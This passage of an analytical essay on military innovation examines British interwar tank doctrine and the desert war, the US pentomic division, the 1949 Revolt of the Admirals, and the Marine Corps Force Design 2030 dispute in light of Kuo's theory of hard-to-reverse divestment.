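The last big trial, in 1934, did more harm than good. George Lindsay, one of the leading tank officers, wanted a mechanised division that included infantry and artillery. Percy Hobart, who commanded the army's tank brigade, wanted tanks to operate with almost no attachments. They agreed to try a temporary force of all arms, with Lindsay in command. It had three days to get behind an infantry division that had no tanks and destroy its supplies and command posts. The defenders sent motorised units behind Lindsay's force, blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns, and defeated it. The Royal Tank Corps blamed Lindsay's handling and adopted Hobart's concept. The trial had discredited the concept closer to what the Germans chose, and the army kept the worse one. The armoured division it designed in the late 1930s had a single infantry battalion, and during the war the standard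 number became four.

The German army had far fewer tanks and less experience with them, since the Versailles treaty banned tanks and limited the army to 100,000 men. But it had one main task, to defend Germany against France and Poland and eventually to overturn the treaty. German governments shared that aim, so officers could expect money and men, and after 1933 Hitler supplied both. The army considered two radical substitutes for a mass army. General Hans von Seeckt proposed a small professional force that would strike before the enemy had mobilised, and other officers planned a guerrilla war. The army dropped Seeckt's plan after the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 persuaded it that his estimates were exaggerated. It dropped the guerrilla plan after the plan failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929. By 1932 it had settled on tanks that worked with motorised infantry, artillery and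 engineers. Even so, the tank divisions turned out to have too many tanks for their other arms.

The British and German armies fought each other in North Africa from early 1941, in open desert that should have suited British ideas better than German ones.

| Battle | Dates | Result for the British |
|---|---|---|
| Rommel's first offensive | March–May 1941 | Lost all of Libya except the port of Tobruk |
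| Operation Brevity | 15–16 May 1941 | Failed to reach Tobruk |
| Operation Battleaxe | 15–17 June 1941 | Failed to reach Tobruk, with shocking tank losses |
| Operation Crusader | November–December 1941 | Relieved Tobruk with far greater numbers, again losing many tanks |
| Gazala | May–June 1942 | Lost Tobruk and retreated into Egypt |
| First El Alamein | July 1942 | Stopped Rommel, but British counterattacks failed |
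| Alam Halfa | August–September 1942 | Stopped Rommel again |
| Second El Alamein | October–November 1942 | Won, with 13,110 dead, wounded and missing |

The defeats matched the warnings of the 1920s. General Erwin Rommel, the German commander, pushed anti-tank guns forward and drew British tanks onto them, while his own tanks looked for supply columns and infantry. British artillery could have suppressed those guns, but it had no standard method for supporting fast tanks, and the armoured divisions tended to leave their guns and infantry in the rear. Major General William Gott, who commanded a British armoured division, thought the Germans had the advantage because they coordinated guns, infantry and tanks in every phase of battle. The infantry divisions suffered too. They had learned to rely on tanks for protection, and before Operation Crusader they insisted on having some nearby, so the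 army scattered its armour.

From July 1942 the British relearned the older methods, as Kuo's theory predicts. They concentrated their artillery and gave the infantry more anti-tank guns. General Bernard Montgomery, who took command in August, spent almost two months rehearsing infantry, artillery and tanks together. Second El Alamein looked much like a battle of 1918, with a long bombardment followed by infantry advancing behind a moving curtain of shells. Montgomery had told the medical services to prepare for 13,000 casualties.

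### Other explanations for the desert defeats

Equipment does not explain the defeats well. The British usually had more tanks, guns and infantry, and on most accounts their tanks were about as good as the German ones, though less reliable. The Germans did have better anti-tank guns. Lack of money before the war is also a weak explanation, since the German army had been even shorter of tanks. Poor training does not explain the defeats well either, since Hobart had trained the British force in Egypt specifically for desert war. Rommel was in command during most of the British victories as well as the defeats, so his talent cannot explain the change from defeat to victory. Montgomery's arrival cannot fully explain it either, because the British first stopped Rommel in July 1942, under Claude Auchinleck.

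The location of the fighting is harder to dismiss. El Alamein is close to Alexandria, the main British base, while Rommel's supplies had to travel hundreds of miles along the coast. Tanks could not easily cross the Qattara Depression to the south, so neither side could drive round the flank as they had done further west. A narrow front favours careful, rehearsed attacks supported by massed artillery. Some of the improvement that Kuo attributes to the old methods probably came from the terrain and the shorter British supply line.

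Historians also disagree about what went wrong before the war. Searle (2023), in *The Great Doctrine Disaster*, concludes that British armoured doctrine was coherent and innovative until 1935. That year the army suppressed a manual on tank training, and it went on to mechanise the cavalry instead of expanding the Royal Tank Corps. If Searle is right, the army's mistake was to abandon promising work, and Kuo blames the reformers for problems that arose afterwards. But the evidence on anti-tank guns supports Kuo, because tanks' vulnerability to them was on record by 1928, well before the manual was suppressed, and the most influential reformers had already decided that the answer was to go faster.

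Tuck (2023), a land warfare specialist at King's College London, accepts Kuo's reading and points out that the British effort looked modern. The army embraced a new technology, set up an experimental force, ran innovative exercises and wrote forward-looking doctrine. A reviewer judging by those signs would have rated the effort highly.

### The pentomic division

In the 1950s, President Eisenhower's defence policy, the New Look, relied on nuclear weapons delivered from the air and left the US Army short of money. The Army still expected to meet a much larger Soviet force in Europe. *The Rise and Fall of the Pentomic Army* (Williams, 2022) describes how Army leaders looked for a role in what they called limited atomic war, in which ground forces would fire nuclear weapons at each other without attacking cities.

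Army leaders thought the existing division would be too easy a target. It had three regiments, and a commander normally kept two at the front and one in reserve, so an enemy could stop the advance with one atomic strike and destroy the reserve with another. The pentomic division, which the Army used from 1956, had five "battle groups" of five companies each, which would spread out and fight alone if they had to, in any direction. Soviet troops would have to gather in large numbers between the groups to break through, and the division would then hit them with its own nuclear weapons. The Army also wanted the division light enough to travel by air, and it removed the regimental headquarters between the division commander and the fighting units.

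The Army had tested several atomic concepts in a 1955 exercise called Sage Brush. Observers noted that planners kept giving commanders more subordinate units to find the most that one commander could control. The pentomic design later failed because commanders could not control their units. A division commander had to direct five battle groups across a front of twenty to twenty-five kilometres, and the radios of the time were inadequate for this.

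The new division also had less conventional firepower than the old one, so it was badly suited to a war without nuclear weapons. When the plan came out, Time reported that it would shrink infantry divisions by almost a fifth and airborne divisions by a third. The Army never wrote the atomic doctrine into a field manual, and most troops kept training for conventional war. Only commanders at division level or above could release nuclear weapons. Wargames suggested that any use of them would quickly lead to a large exchange, so the kind of war the Army had designed the division for might never happen. The reorganisation was also supposed to save money by substituting firepower for men, but the new division cost about 35 percent more per soldier. The plan seems to have appealed to the Army partly because it gave the Army a reason to ask for equipment it had wanted for years.

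In 1962 the Army began returning to a three-brigade structure, known as the ROAD division. Kuo uses the pentomic and ROAD divisions as one of his three comparisons. The pentomic division fits his account of how a desperate service makes decisions, but it cannot support his claim about battlefield results. No pentomic division fought a major war, so a supporter could still argue that the concept might have worked in the war it was designed for.

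The Army reversed its mistake in about six years, much faster than the Dutch are likely to get their tanks back. It had rearranged its infantry and tanks without giving them up, and its troops had kept up their conventional skills. Australia, an ally, copied the mistake. It adopted a similar "pentropic" division in 1960 and abandoned it in 1965. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, the experiment disrupted the army and upset its part-time soldiers "for no perceivable advantage".

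### The Revolt of the Admirals

In 1949 the US Navy and the Air Force argued publicly over whether atomic bombers had made large aircraft carriers unnecessary. *The Revolt of the Admirals*, a history by the Navy's own Naval History and Heritage Command, traces the quarrel to the different lessons that airmen and sailors drew from the Second World War. Airmen believed that strategic bombing (attacks on an enemy's cities and industry) had won the war. A government survey found the bombing less effective than they claimed, but they blamed any shortfall on commanders diverting aircraft to help the Army and Navy. The Navy believed that the Pacific war had proved the value of carriers.

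The Air Force became a separate service in 1947. President Truman was cutting the defence budget while relations with the Soviet Union worsened, so the Navy and the Air Force had more to do and less money. In March 1948 the service chiefs agreed that the Navy would keep its own aircraft and that the Air Force would be solely responsible for strategic bombing. The Navy still wanted a very large carrier, the *United States*. According to Smithsonian Magazine, its aircraft could have carried atomic bombs to targets 1,000 miles away, which the Air Force saw as its own job. In May 1948 all the chiefs except the Air Force's approved the ship, and Congress funded it.

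Louis Johnson became secretary of defense in March 1949 and asked the chiefs to review the carrier again. This time the Army sided with the Air Force. The Navy put the price of the ship at $190 million. *The Battle of the B-36*, from Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is published by an association that supports the Air Force, adds the cost of the 39 other ships in the carrier's task force, for a total of $1.265 billion. The Navy laid the keel on 18 April. Five days later Johnson cancelled the ship without consulting John Sullivan, the secretary of the Navy, or Admiral Louis Denfeld, the chief of naval operations. He had decided before he received the chiefs' final advice. Sullivan resigned in anger. His successor, Francis Matthews, was a lawyer and businessman with no experience of the federal government.

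The Navy's supporters then attacked the Air Force's B-36, a very long-range bomber that was competing for the same money. They had a serious military argument that Soviet defences could intercept it. The Navy publicly disputed the Air Force's claim that the bomber was immune to interception (Naval Gazing, 2020). But Cedric Worth, a civilian in the department, had meanwhile written an anonymous paper with a naval officer's help, alleging that Johnson and the secretary of the Air Force had backed the B-36 for corrupt reasons. Worth gave copies to members of Congress and to Glenn Martin, whose company competed with the maker of the B-36. Representative James Van Zandt repeated the allegations on the floor of the House, and Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, scheduled hearings.

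The first round began on 9 August 1949. No witness or document supported the charges of corruption, and at the end of the month Worth admitted that he had written the paper. Many reporters concluded that the Navy's leaders had organised the whole thing. Captain Arleigh Burke, whose office prepared the Navy's arguments against the Air Force, had already warned that the inquiry might turn at any time "into an investigation of the Navy".

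In the weeks that followed, Captain John Crommelin, a naval aviator, held an unauthorised press conference to oppose unifying the services under one department. Matthews ordered officers to express their views only through official channels. An admiral leaked a false story that Matthews had forbidden testimony against the B-36, and investigators searched Burke's office for the source of the leak. Crommelin held a second press conference, and Matthews suspended him.

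When the hearings resumed on 6 October, some naval officers laughed aloud at Matthews's testimony. Serving and retired officers then argued against the B-36 and for carriers, and Denfeld closed the Navy's case on 13 October. He criticised the budget cuts and the cancellation of the carrier, contradicting both Matthews and Johnson. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied by accusing the Navy's leaders of undermining civilian control of the military. On 27 October Matthews and Johnson got Truman's approval to remove Denfeld. The next chief of naval operations closed Burke's office almost immediately.

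Denfeld lost his job even though he had dissented legitimately, by testifying before a congressional committee that was entitled to hear him. Worth's paper was not a legitimate way to dissent, but many people outside the Navy saw it and Denfeld's testimony as parts of one campaign, so the paper's false allegations made the serious argument about the bomber easier to ignore.

### What Korea showed

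The Korean War broke out eight months after Denfeld's removal. In the early days naval aviation supplied most of the air support for ground troops, and later the carriers' mobility proved valuable. The Naval History and Heritage Command recalls that some critics had called carriers obsolete in the atomic age, and Korea embarrassed them badly. But the carriers off Korea were of a type designed for the Second World War. The war showed the value of a proven capability that the Navy had kept, but it did not test the cancelled ship, whose main purpose was to launch atomic bombers. The Navy had wanted that ship partly to avoid losing the nuclear mission to the Air Force.

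One of the cases in *Military Magic* is the Air Force's performance in Korea. After 1945 the service had put most of its effort into strategic bombing and let its support for ground troops decline. During the war, its older B-29 bombers ran out of large industrial targets within a few months, and the B-36 dropped no bombs. The Air Force switched some squadrons from jets back to propeller-driven Mustangs, which could use rough Korean airfields and stay longer over the front. An airman could argue that the country had bought the atomic bombers to deter the Soviet Union, and that the Soviets never attacked. That may be true, but the Korean War could not confirm or refute it.

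The Korean War ended the dispute mainly by ending the shortage of money. Defence budgets tripled, each service could afford what it wanted, and in 1951 the Navy ordered its first supercarrier, the Forrestal. Kuo told the Schar School that "we cannot outsource those answers to the military", and thinks civilians and officers have to work them out together. In 1949, by contrast, the civilian in charge asked the officers for advice and decided without waiting for it.

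### When the objectors were wrong

Officers who resist a new weapon are sometimes mistaken. Between the world wars, many American admirals still saw the battleship as the decisive ship and aircraft as its helpers. According to FitzSimonds's (2002) review of William McBride's *Technological Change and the United States Navy, 1865–1945*, the Navy's leaders generally resisted any technology that threatened the current capital ship, the large warship at the centre of the fleet, because it would have given power to people with different skills. The admirals were wrong about the next war. At Midway in June 1942, carrier aircraft decided the battle, and the two fleets' big guns never fired at each other.

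The US Navy overcame its admirals' resistance to carriers without scrapping their battleships. In 1922 it commissioned its first carrier, the Langley, a converted coal ship. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation* describes how the ship, intended as "no more than an experiment", became a proving ground for tactics. The Navy then added better carriers. By 1941 it had a working carrier force, and the admirals' mistake about battleships did not lose it the war.

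Brigadier General Billy Mitchell of the Army, the battleship's loudest critic, argued that land-based aircraft had made surface fleets obsolete. His bombers sank a captured German battleship in a test in 1921. He was right that battleships were vulnerable but wrong about surface fleets as a whole. If the United States had followed his advice, it might have had no carriers in the Pacific.

Van Tol's *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (1997) treats the Royal Navy as less successful with carriers than the U.S. Navy, and many scholars attribute its record to conservatism. Kuo disagrees in *Military Innovation and Technological Determinism* (2020). The British used their carriers differently because they had bases near the likely battles and expected attack by land-based aircraft in the North Sea and the Mediterranean. Kuo judges that their approach was effective for the first couple of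 years of the Second World War. If he is right, both navies may have had good reasons for reaching different conclusions about the same weapon.

Major General Herr, the American cavalry chief who refused to give up horses for tanks, has no such defence. Neither do the Royal Air Force leaders of the 1930s who wanted bombers ahead of home-defence fighters, as the Battle of Britain showed in 1940. Herr and the RAF leaders were resisting something that other officers had already built and tried, or could see working abroad. The British critics of all-tank brigades and the doubters about the pentomic division were resisting a plan to replace proven units with something that had done poorly in trials or had hardly been tested. These few cases suggest asking whether the replacement has already been shown to work, but they don't give a reliable way to tell good objectors from bad ones.

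### Why the remembered cases mislead

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often new concepts succeed. In a 2006 review of the field, Adam Grissom found that scholars had studied only reforms that made forces more effective. Stephen Rosen left mistaken innovations out of his book because, after a long search, he could find no clear case of one in the US military. The pentomic division looks like a candidate, but it never fought, and historians usually don't call a change a failure until it has been tested in war.

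Victory also improves the reputation of the winning side's ideas. Tuck cites the historian Michael Neiberg's remark that authors often write military history to explain why the winners won, which can lead readers to assume that the winning side had foreseen how war would change. Germany's victory over France in 1940 produced the legend of an army transformed by machines, although that army used more horses than the British army had in the First World War. Accounts of American carriers have followed a similar pattern. According to Military Strategy Magazine, earlier accounts stressed the number of ships and the quality of the aircraft, while later ones emphasise how poor coordination and intelligence left the outcome of the 1942 battles uncertain.

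War on the Rocks' *Buggy Whips and Segways* lists several failed military concepts, including the US Navy's flying aircraft carriers of the 1930s, nuclear-powered bombers, and a giant Soviet craft that skimmed over the sea. The services that tried them did not scrap large proven forces to pay for them, so few people outside the field remember the arguments over them.

An invented example shows how much looking only at famous cases can distort the record. Suppose services gave up a proven force for an untested concept forty times in a century. Four changes led to famous victories, four led to famous defeats, and the other thirty-two were never seriously tested or made little difference. Someone who knew only the famous cases would conclude that such a decision is equally likely to end in a great victory or a great defeat. In fact, the usual result would have been some waste and disruption,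 and there would be very little evidence of how most of the concepts would have done in war.

Kuo's cases have the same limitation, although he chose them partly to correct the bias towards success. He picked British armour knowing how it had performed in the desert. The case can show that the sequence he describes happens, and it gives planners a good list of warning signs, but it cannot show how often services under that kind of pressure go wrong or how many have gambled and been lucky. Measuring that would require a list of every large divestment in a period, including the uneventful ones, and a way to score changes that were never tested in combat. Force Design, which may be a modern instance of Kuo's pattern, would belong on that list but could not yet be scored.

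## The Marine Corps dispute over Force Design

Some opponents of Force Design have judged it by Kuo's theory. Jerry McAbee and Mike Hayes, two retired Marine brigadier generals, called it a harmful innovation in The National Interest's *Marine Generals* and cited the pentomic division as an earlier failure. They asked Congress for hearings with witnesses on both sides. General Berger had drawn up the plan in eight months. By the time its best-known opponents went public, the Corps had closed its last tank battalion.

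### Why Berger paid for the change with cuts

Berger became commandant in July 2019 and issued his guidance to the Corps that month. He made the redesign his top priority and wrote, in a line Task & Purpose later quoted, that the Corps must give up older capabilities that did not suit its future "regardless of their past operational efficacy".

In 2018 the Pentagon told the services to prepare for China and Russia rather than for militants in the Middle East. Berger had also taken part in wargames about fighting such opponents for five years. In the March 2020 plan he argued that the Corps still had its basic shape from the 1950s, which suited large landings under fire and long campaigns ashore. Accurate long-range missiles had made it too dangerous to gather a landing fleet near China. His predecessor, General Robert Neller, had already concluded that the Corps was not organised or equipped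 for the wars ahead.

Berger wanted small groups of Marines, which he called stand-in forces, to stay within range of China's missiles on the islands that run from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. The other services would fire at the Chinese fleet from a safe distance. The Marines would hide, move often, find Chinese ships for the US fleet and sink some themselves. The main unit for this work is the Marine littoral regiment, which has 1,800 to 2,000 Marines and sailors. It combines an infantry battalion, an anti-ship missile battery, an air defence battalion and a supply battalion.

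Berger assumed the Corps would get no extra money, so he looked for savings in the existing force. He dropped the requirement to be able to land two brigades against an enemy, which had set the size of the force. He could then cut three of the 24 active infantry battalions, along with the artillery, vehicles and helicopters that would have supported them. He expected to save $12 billion. According to Marine Corps Times' *First to fight* (2022), he often said he would have kept the tanks if he had had the money.

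Brian Beaudreault, a lieutenant general who retired in 2021, questioned whether the Corps had pressed Congress and the White House hard enough for a bigger budget. Robert Work, a former Marine artillery officer who became deputy secretary of defense, thought the Corps had no choice but to find the money in its own budget. Work (2023) reported in *Marine Force Design* that Berger had by then cut $17 billion from existing forces. Such savings do not always go to new forces, but the Pentagon took only $2 billion for its own bills and let Berger spend the other $15 billion on the new force. Work saw no chance that the Pentagon would have found $15 billion for the Marines any other way.

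Berger acknowledged that the wargames behind the plan had not been designed to test its specific recommendations and that experiments had been limited. He still listed several cuts, including the tanks, as findings in which he had high confidence.

### What the Corps cut

The table compares the force Berger inherited with his plan and with later decisions. The figures come from the plan, Work and the Congressional Research Service.

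| | Before | March 2020 plan | Later decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank companies | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Cannon batteries | 21 | 5 | 7, counting reserves |
| Rocket and missile batteries | 7 | 21 | 20 |
| Active infantry battalions | 24 | 21 | 21 |
| Marines in each infantry battalion | 896 | 735 | 811 |
| Squadrons of Osprey transport aircraft | 17 | 14 | 16 |
| Drone squadrons | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Marine littoral regiments | 0 | 3 | 2 |

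The plan also cut about 12,000 Marines by 2030, along with all the bridging companies and all three active law enforcement battalions. Fighter squadrons would have ten F-35s each instead of sixteen. The equipment the Corps disposed of in 2020 was worth only $494 million, so most of the $17 billion in savings presumably came from pay, upkeep and purchases that the Corps no longer had to fund.

Both sides got some of these numbers wrong. Paul Van Riper, a retired lieutenant general, wrote that the infantry battalions would have 41 percent fewer Marines. Even under the 2020 plan, the fall would have been about 28 percent. Two other retired generals, John Sheehan and James Amos, later put the loss at 21 percent. Work called that figure wrong because the number of battalions had fallen by only 12.5 percent. But Sheehan and Amos were right, because the battalions had also shrunk. Twenty-four battalions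 of 896 Marines come to about 21,500 people, and twenty-one of 811 come to about 17,000, a fall of 21 percent.

Work also wrote that the Corps would go from 39 firing batteries to 33, a cut of 15 percent. The cannon and rocket batteries he lists add up to 36 before and 27 after, a cut of 25 percent, possibly because he mixed active and reserve units. His main point still holds, because most of the new batteries fire much farther than a cannon and many can hit ships. But readers of either side's articles would have had trouble finding out how much the Corps was giving up.

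### The retired generals go public

Berger had shown the plan to the leaders of the congressional defence committees before releasing it, according to Defense Daily's *Marine Corps Releasing Force Design Review For 2030 Within Weeks*. Public criticism came quickly, though not from the generals. About five weeks after the announcement, the defence analyst Daniel Gouré wrote to the Wall Street Journal that there were sound reasons to question the redesign (*Letters*, 2020).

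The retired officers objected in private for two years. Some talked to Berger and his staff, and 22 retired four-star generals signed a letter of concern that he did not answer, according to Breaking Defense (2022). In March 2022 several former commandants and other retired generals spent seven hours at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, telling him that the design would damage the Corps's global role. Berger said little. When Charles Krulak, a former commandant, emailed him the next day, he replied that he would continue with the design. The Wall Street Journal reported the meeting in December 2023, and Vermilion China's *Response to WSJ Article on USMC Force Design 2030* reproduces the article with hostile comments.

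The articles began that month, when Van Riper (2022) warned in *Jeopardizing national security* that for up to eight years the Corps would be "neither fish nor fowl", since it would have lost its old strength before it gained the new one. Four days later the Wall Street Journal published *Momentous Changes in the U.S. Marine Corps’ Force Organization Deserve Debate*, in which Jim Webb, a former Marine, senator and secretary of the Navy, asked what formal review Berger had needed before he announced such changes. In April, Krulak, Sheehan and Anthony Zinni, a former head of US Central Command, attacked the loss of tanks and artillery in the Washington Post. Politico counted more than two dozen retired generals in the campaign.

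The core group took the name Chowder II from the Chowder Society, a group of Marines who fought the Truman administration's attempts to shrink the Corps after 1945. In December 2022, Sheehan and Amos claimed in The National Interest's *Former Marine Generals* that the group had hundreds of supporters. Work guessed that fewer than thirty people were responsible for most of its activity and noted that it would not publish a list of members.

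Chowder II's members met regularly and drafted their own plan, according to a BBC article that Transcend Media Service reposted as *How US Marines Are Being Reshaped for China ‘Threat’*. In The Hill, supporters said the plan would rebuild a Corps that could answer several threats anywhere in the world, and argued that wars end sooner when one side manoeuvres than when both defend. They also wanted the Corps to return to its older decision process, in which staff first developed a concept and studied what it required, and the Corps kept its existing forces until the new ones were proven.

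Zinni told Marine Corps Times that he would have had no argument with Berger if the commandant had split off "a couple of units" for the island mission. He opposed converting the whole Corps to one concept. His proposal resembles the pilot program one would choose under the theory of irreversible choices. But a pilot would not have freed much money, and Berger thought China would not give him time to finish a pilot before expanding it.

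### Tanks, cannon and combined arms

Van Riper described combined arms as a trap for the enemy. Artillery and aircraft drive enemy soldiers into trenches, and infantry and tanks then advance on them. If the soldiers get up to fight, the artillery hits them. He believed a Corps with no tanks and few cannon could no longer set this trap. Chowder II added that the Corps was coming close to breaking the law that requires it to provide forces of combined arms.

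Work answered that Marine doctrine does not specify which weapons to use. It defines combined arms as using weapons together so that an enemy who escapes one becomes more exposed to another, and missiles, drones and electronic jamming can do that too. He is probably right about the law, since Congress wrote the requirement and has funded the plan anyway. The tactical question is less clear. Cannon can fire for hours in any weather, while missiles are expensive and a unit carries few of them. Sheehan and Amos dismissed the suggestion that cyber operations could fill the gap, arguing that no army had ever "cybered" a river crossing.

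Work made a much better case against the tanks themselves. By 2019 the Corps could have put at most 168 of them into a fight, and they needed their own fuel trucks, bridges and recovery vehicles. With modern protection a tank would weigh about 80 tons, too much for the Navy's landing craft. He also pointed out that when the critics were in charge, they had for decades sent a Marine unit out from Japan each year without tanks. When Krulak was commandant, a senator quoted him as wanting to get rid of the tank fleet.

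The unit from Japan fought in Fallujah in 2004 with an Army tank company on its flank. Work offered this as proof that Marines can borrow tanks, but it also suggests that Marines needed tanks in the city. Berger was counting on the Army to supply armour in future wars. The Army was close by in Iraq, but in a sudden crisis overseas its tanks might be a month away by ship.

The two sides came close to agreeing about the guns. B. A. Friedman, a Marine reserve officer who supported the plan, thought the Corps's towed 155 mm howitzers would not survive long against a strong enemy and suggested a lighter, self-propelled gun. Beaudreault, who opposed the plan, also wanted the Corps to consider a lighter howitzer.

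### Wars in other places

Critics feared that the Corps would prepare for one war in one region and then have to fight somewhere else. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS, predicted that a force built for islands in the western Pacific would be badly designed for the land campaigns it was most likely to fight. Berger had invited this criticism. CSIS's *Marine Corps Force Design 2030* quotes his statement that the Corps would "not seek to hedge or balance" its investments against lesser contingencies. In May 2022, however, he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the country could not afford to build a force for "one threat, one region, or one form of warfare". He may have meant that forces built for China would also work elsewhere, but the two statements left it unclear how much risk he was accepting.

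The plan's defenders argued that the forces would also be effective elsewhere. Dakota Wood, a retired Marine colonel at the Heritage Foundation, reasoned that Marines who could survive against China could easily adapt to a weaker enemy. Work added that only two of the seven infantry regiments would become littoral regiments and that analysis of the war plans showed that 21 battalions were enough. Sheehan and Amos counted only 16 because they thought five of the 21 would be too specialised to fight as ordinary infantry.

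Wood's argument is weakest where the weaker enemy poses a different kind of problem. A missile battery trained to sink destroyers is little use in clearing a town, and littoral regiments have no tanks or cannon. The Corps has answered this partly by leaving most of its infantry outside those regiments. In late 2023, while Israel fought in Gaza and Iranian-backed forces fired on ships, a Marine expeditionary unit was on station in the Red Sea. Sam Mundy, who commanded the Marines in the Middle East until 2021, took the crisis as a warning about "hyper-optimization". Vermilion China's commentator saw the deployment as evidence that the Corps could still respond. But an expeditionary unit has only a few thousand Marines, and the critics worried mainly about a larger war.

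Work also appealed to civilian authority, arguing that two administrations had named China as the priority and that a commandant who ignored this would deserve to lose his job. The critics accepted that priority but disputed how the Corps should serve it. The Army had kept its tanks under the same Pentagon strategy. Commandants and critics could both cite official guidance on China, but it did not settle how many cannon the Corps needed.

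### Supplying the islands

Sheehan and Amos compared the small missile teams to the garrison of Wake Island, which Japan captured in 1941. They thought the teams would be too far apart to help one another and too close to China for anyone to reinforce or resupply them. They also argued that submarines, bombers and the Army's new missile units could sink the same ships at less risk. Bing West, a Marine veteran and former Pentagon official, said the teams' missile could not reach an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait from the nearest Japanese island.

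Defenders replied that Marines already on the islands would be harder to find than a ship and could spot targets for other forces. Work called it "a valid concern" that scattered units might not be able to support each other, but thought the other services and allies would reduce the problem. The Marines were also expected to move to longer-range missiles later.

The critics' best evidence concerned supply, and much of it came from the Corps. In his 2020 plan Berger wrote that forces unable to sustain themselves within enemy range would be liabilities. Three years later the Corps admitted that its logistics did not meet the needs of the future force. It also said it needed 35 medium landing ships, which carry troops and supplies between islands and can unload onto a beach. The Navy had once planned to buy between 18 and 35. In late 2024 the Navy abandoned its design because the bids came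 in far over budget, and began looking for an existing ship to adapt.

Berger could not fix the shortage of landing ships alone, since the Navy buys the ships and the Pentagon decides how many. But the plan's dependence on others was already obvious in 2020, when it listed small, cheap landing ships as a shortage. Berger gave up forces he controlled for a force that needed someone else's ships. Work blamed the wider shipping shortage on the Pentagon and the Navy. That is a fair account of who was responsible, but the Marines on the islands would still lack ships.

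### Whether he moved too fast

The critics preferred a process in which a change of this size would take about four years of study, planning and budgeting before the Corps acted. Berger compressed the study into months and promised to keep testing while he made the cuts. He denied that the ideas were new, and in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Force Design 2030 Annual Update* (2022) he traced them to experiments in 1997 and a concept from 2005.

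Work thought that the older process had an unimpressive record. The Osprey first flew in 1989 but did not enter service until 2007. An amphibious vehicle developed the same way cost more than $22 million apiece, and the Pentagon cancelled it after the Corps had spent over $3 billion. He compared a Corps that changed slowly to Kodak, which invented the digital camera and then failed to adapt to it. He also argued that every new military unit is unproven until a war, as Germany's tank divisions were in the 1930s. That example is weaker than he thinks, because Germany did not scrap its infantry to pay for the tanks.

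The Corps cut its law enforcement battalions too hastily. Colonel Jonathan Dunne, a senior officer in the command that develops Marine forces, told Marine Corps Times in 2022 that experiments had shown the Corps had cut too many law enforcement and engineer units. By then it had disbanded two of the three law enforcement battalions. Dunne said the Corps meant to restore the capability but gave no date. If the Corps had run the experiments first, it would not have broken up units that it then had to rebuild.

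Berger changed his mind when evidence came in. After hearing from commanders in the field, he kept two Osprey squadrons that he had planned to cut, and the Corps enlarged its infantry battalions after trials showed that 735 Marines were too few. This is the clearest difference from Kuo's worst case, the British tank enthusiasts of the 1920s, who explained away their bad results. Force Design resembles that case in that the Corps made cuts before it tested the new concept.

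Robert Work argued in 2023 that the debate over cutting first was moot because the Pentagon and Congress had approved the cuts and the Corps had made them. That was true of the tanks, and it shows how a hard-to-reverse commitment can end a debate without settling who was right.

### Secrecy, manners and rank

The Wall Street Journal reported that Berger began with a small planning team and asked its members to sign non-disclosure agreements. Generals who had run operations in Africa and the Middle East said he had not consulted them. Frank McKenzie, who headed Central Command at the time, thought the Corps had left his command out on purpose. Dunne confirmed that a small group had designed the core of the plan, but he said his command had since spoken daily to fleet commanders and the rest of the Pentagon.

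Berger had some reason for secrecy. A plan to abolish the tank force would have been hard to keep quiet once tank officers knew of it, and opponents could have stopped it in Congress before he had made his case. But the commanders he left out were the people most likely to know what the Corps would lose outside the Pacific. Secrecy also weakened his defence later. Critics could reasonably distrust wargames they had not seen, and the Corps's top enlisted Marine could only reply that much of the information was classified.

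Serving officers also disagreed, including Lieutenant General George Smith, who commanded the Marines' large force in California. In April 2022, he sent a classified assessment warning that the loss of aircraft, artillery and supply units would lead to a "fraying of the fabric" of his command. He used the proper channel, and nothing public shows that anyone acted on his warning. The public learned of it only because people familiar with the document told the Wall Street Journal about it after he had retired.

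The retired generals also went through the proper channels first, and so lost their chance to influence what happened to the tanks. While they wrote letters and asked for meetings, the Corps was handing its tanks to the Army. If they had gone to Congress in the spring of 2020, lawmakers could have delayed the transfer with a single line in the defence bill, as they had done for the A-10. Berger's supporters could still complain that the generals went public too soon, though Sheehan and Amos wrote that they did so only with great hesitancy. Deferring to a service's leaders makes sense when they can revisit a decision later, but not when it will be fully carried out within a year.

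The argument soon turned personal. The Marine Corps Gazette's *Modernizing the Corps* (2022) complained that Van Riper had spent much of his article on his own combat record. A writer in 19FortyFive compared the retired generals to grandparents suing for custody. Work accused them of defaming Berger and wrote that their articles read as if ChatGPT had produced them. The Gazette stopped printing the group's work, which had often appeared under pseudonyms, because its publisher found the submissions poorly sourced. In May 2022, a month after his own article, Krulak called for a ceasefire. According to Task & Purpose, he said the debate was becoming "a partisan street fight" full of disinformation and personal attacks. These attacks were far less serious than the anonymous corruption charges of 1949, but they gave Congress a reason to treat the dispute as an internal Marine Corps quarrel.

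Work's more serious complaint was about the generals' standing. He thought that if a sitting chief needed his predecessors' approval, every future chief would need it too. He also disliked retired officers, who carry the prestige of their old rank, campaigning against a plan that civilian leaders had approved. Webb called deference to senior command a "hard-wired tradition", but asked what happens if a policy from the top is flawed, and where it is written that a former commander can "demand a second look". The generals could not block the plan. They took their case to elected lawmakers, who were free to ignore them, and that looks like ordinary persuasion. It would have been more troubling if they had urged serving Marines to resist, but nothing in the public record suggests that they did.

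### Congress and the unpublished review

For two years the generals made little progress in Congress. At a 2022 debate, published as CSIS's *On the Future of the Marine Corps*, Work answered Webb's complaint that the plan had not been properly reviewed by saying that the Pentagon, the White House budget office and Congress had approved it. Berger counted more than 420 briefings on the plan. In May 2022 and May 2023, groups of senators and representatives asked the committees that control defence spending to fund it. Representative Seth Moulton, a former Marine officer, heard the generals out and said he worried only that the Corps might be moving too slowly. The Pentagon added money so that parts of the plan could be ready by 2027 instead of 2030.

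Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska, a colonel in the Marine reserve, was more doubtful. He got a provision into the fiscal 2024 defence act, section 1076, that ordered the secretary of defense to seek an independent review of the Corps's modernisation from a federally funded research centre. In Defense News' *Defense bill calls for outside scrutiny of Marines modernization plan* (2023), Cancian took this as a sign that lawmakers were listening to the critics. The Pentagon had three months to arrange a contract and the researchers then had a year to report, according to War on the Rocks, so the review should have been ready by about spring 2025.

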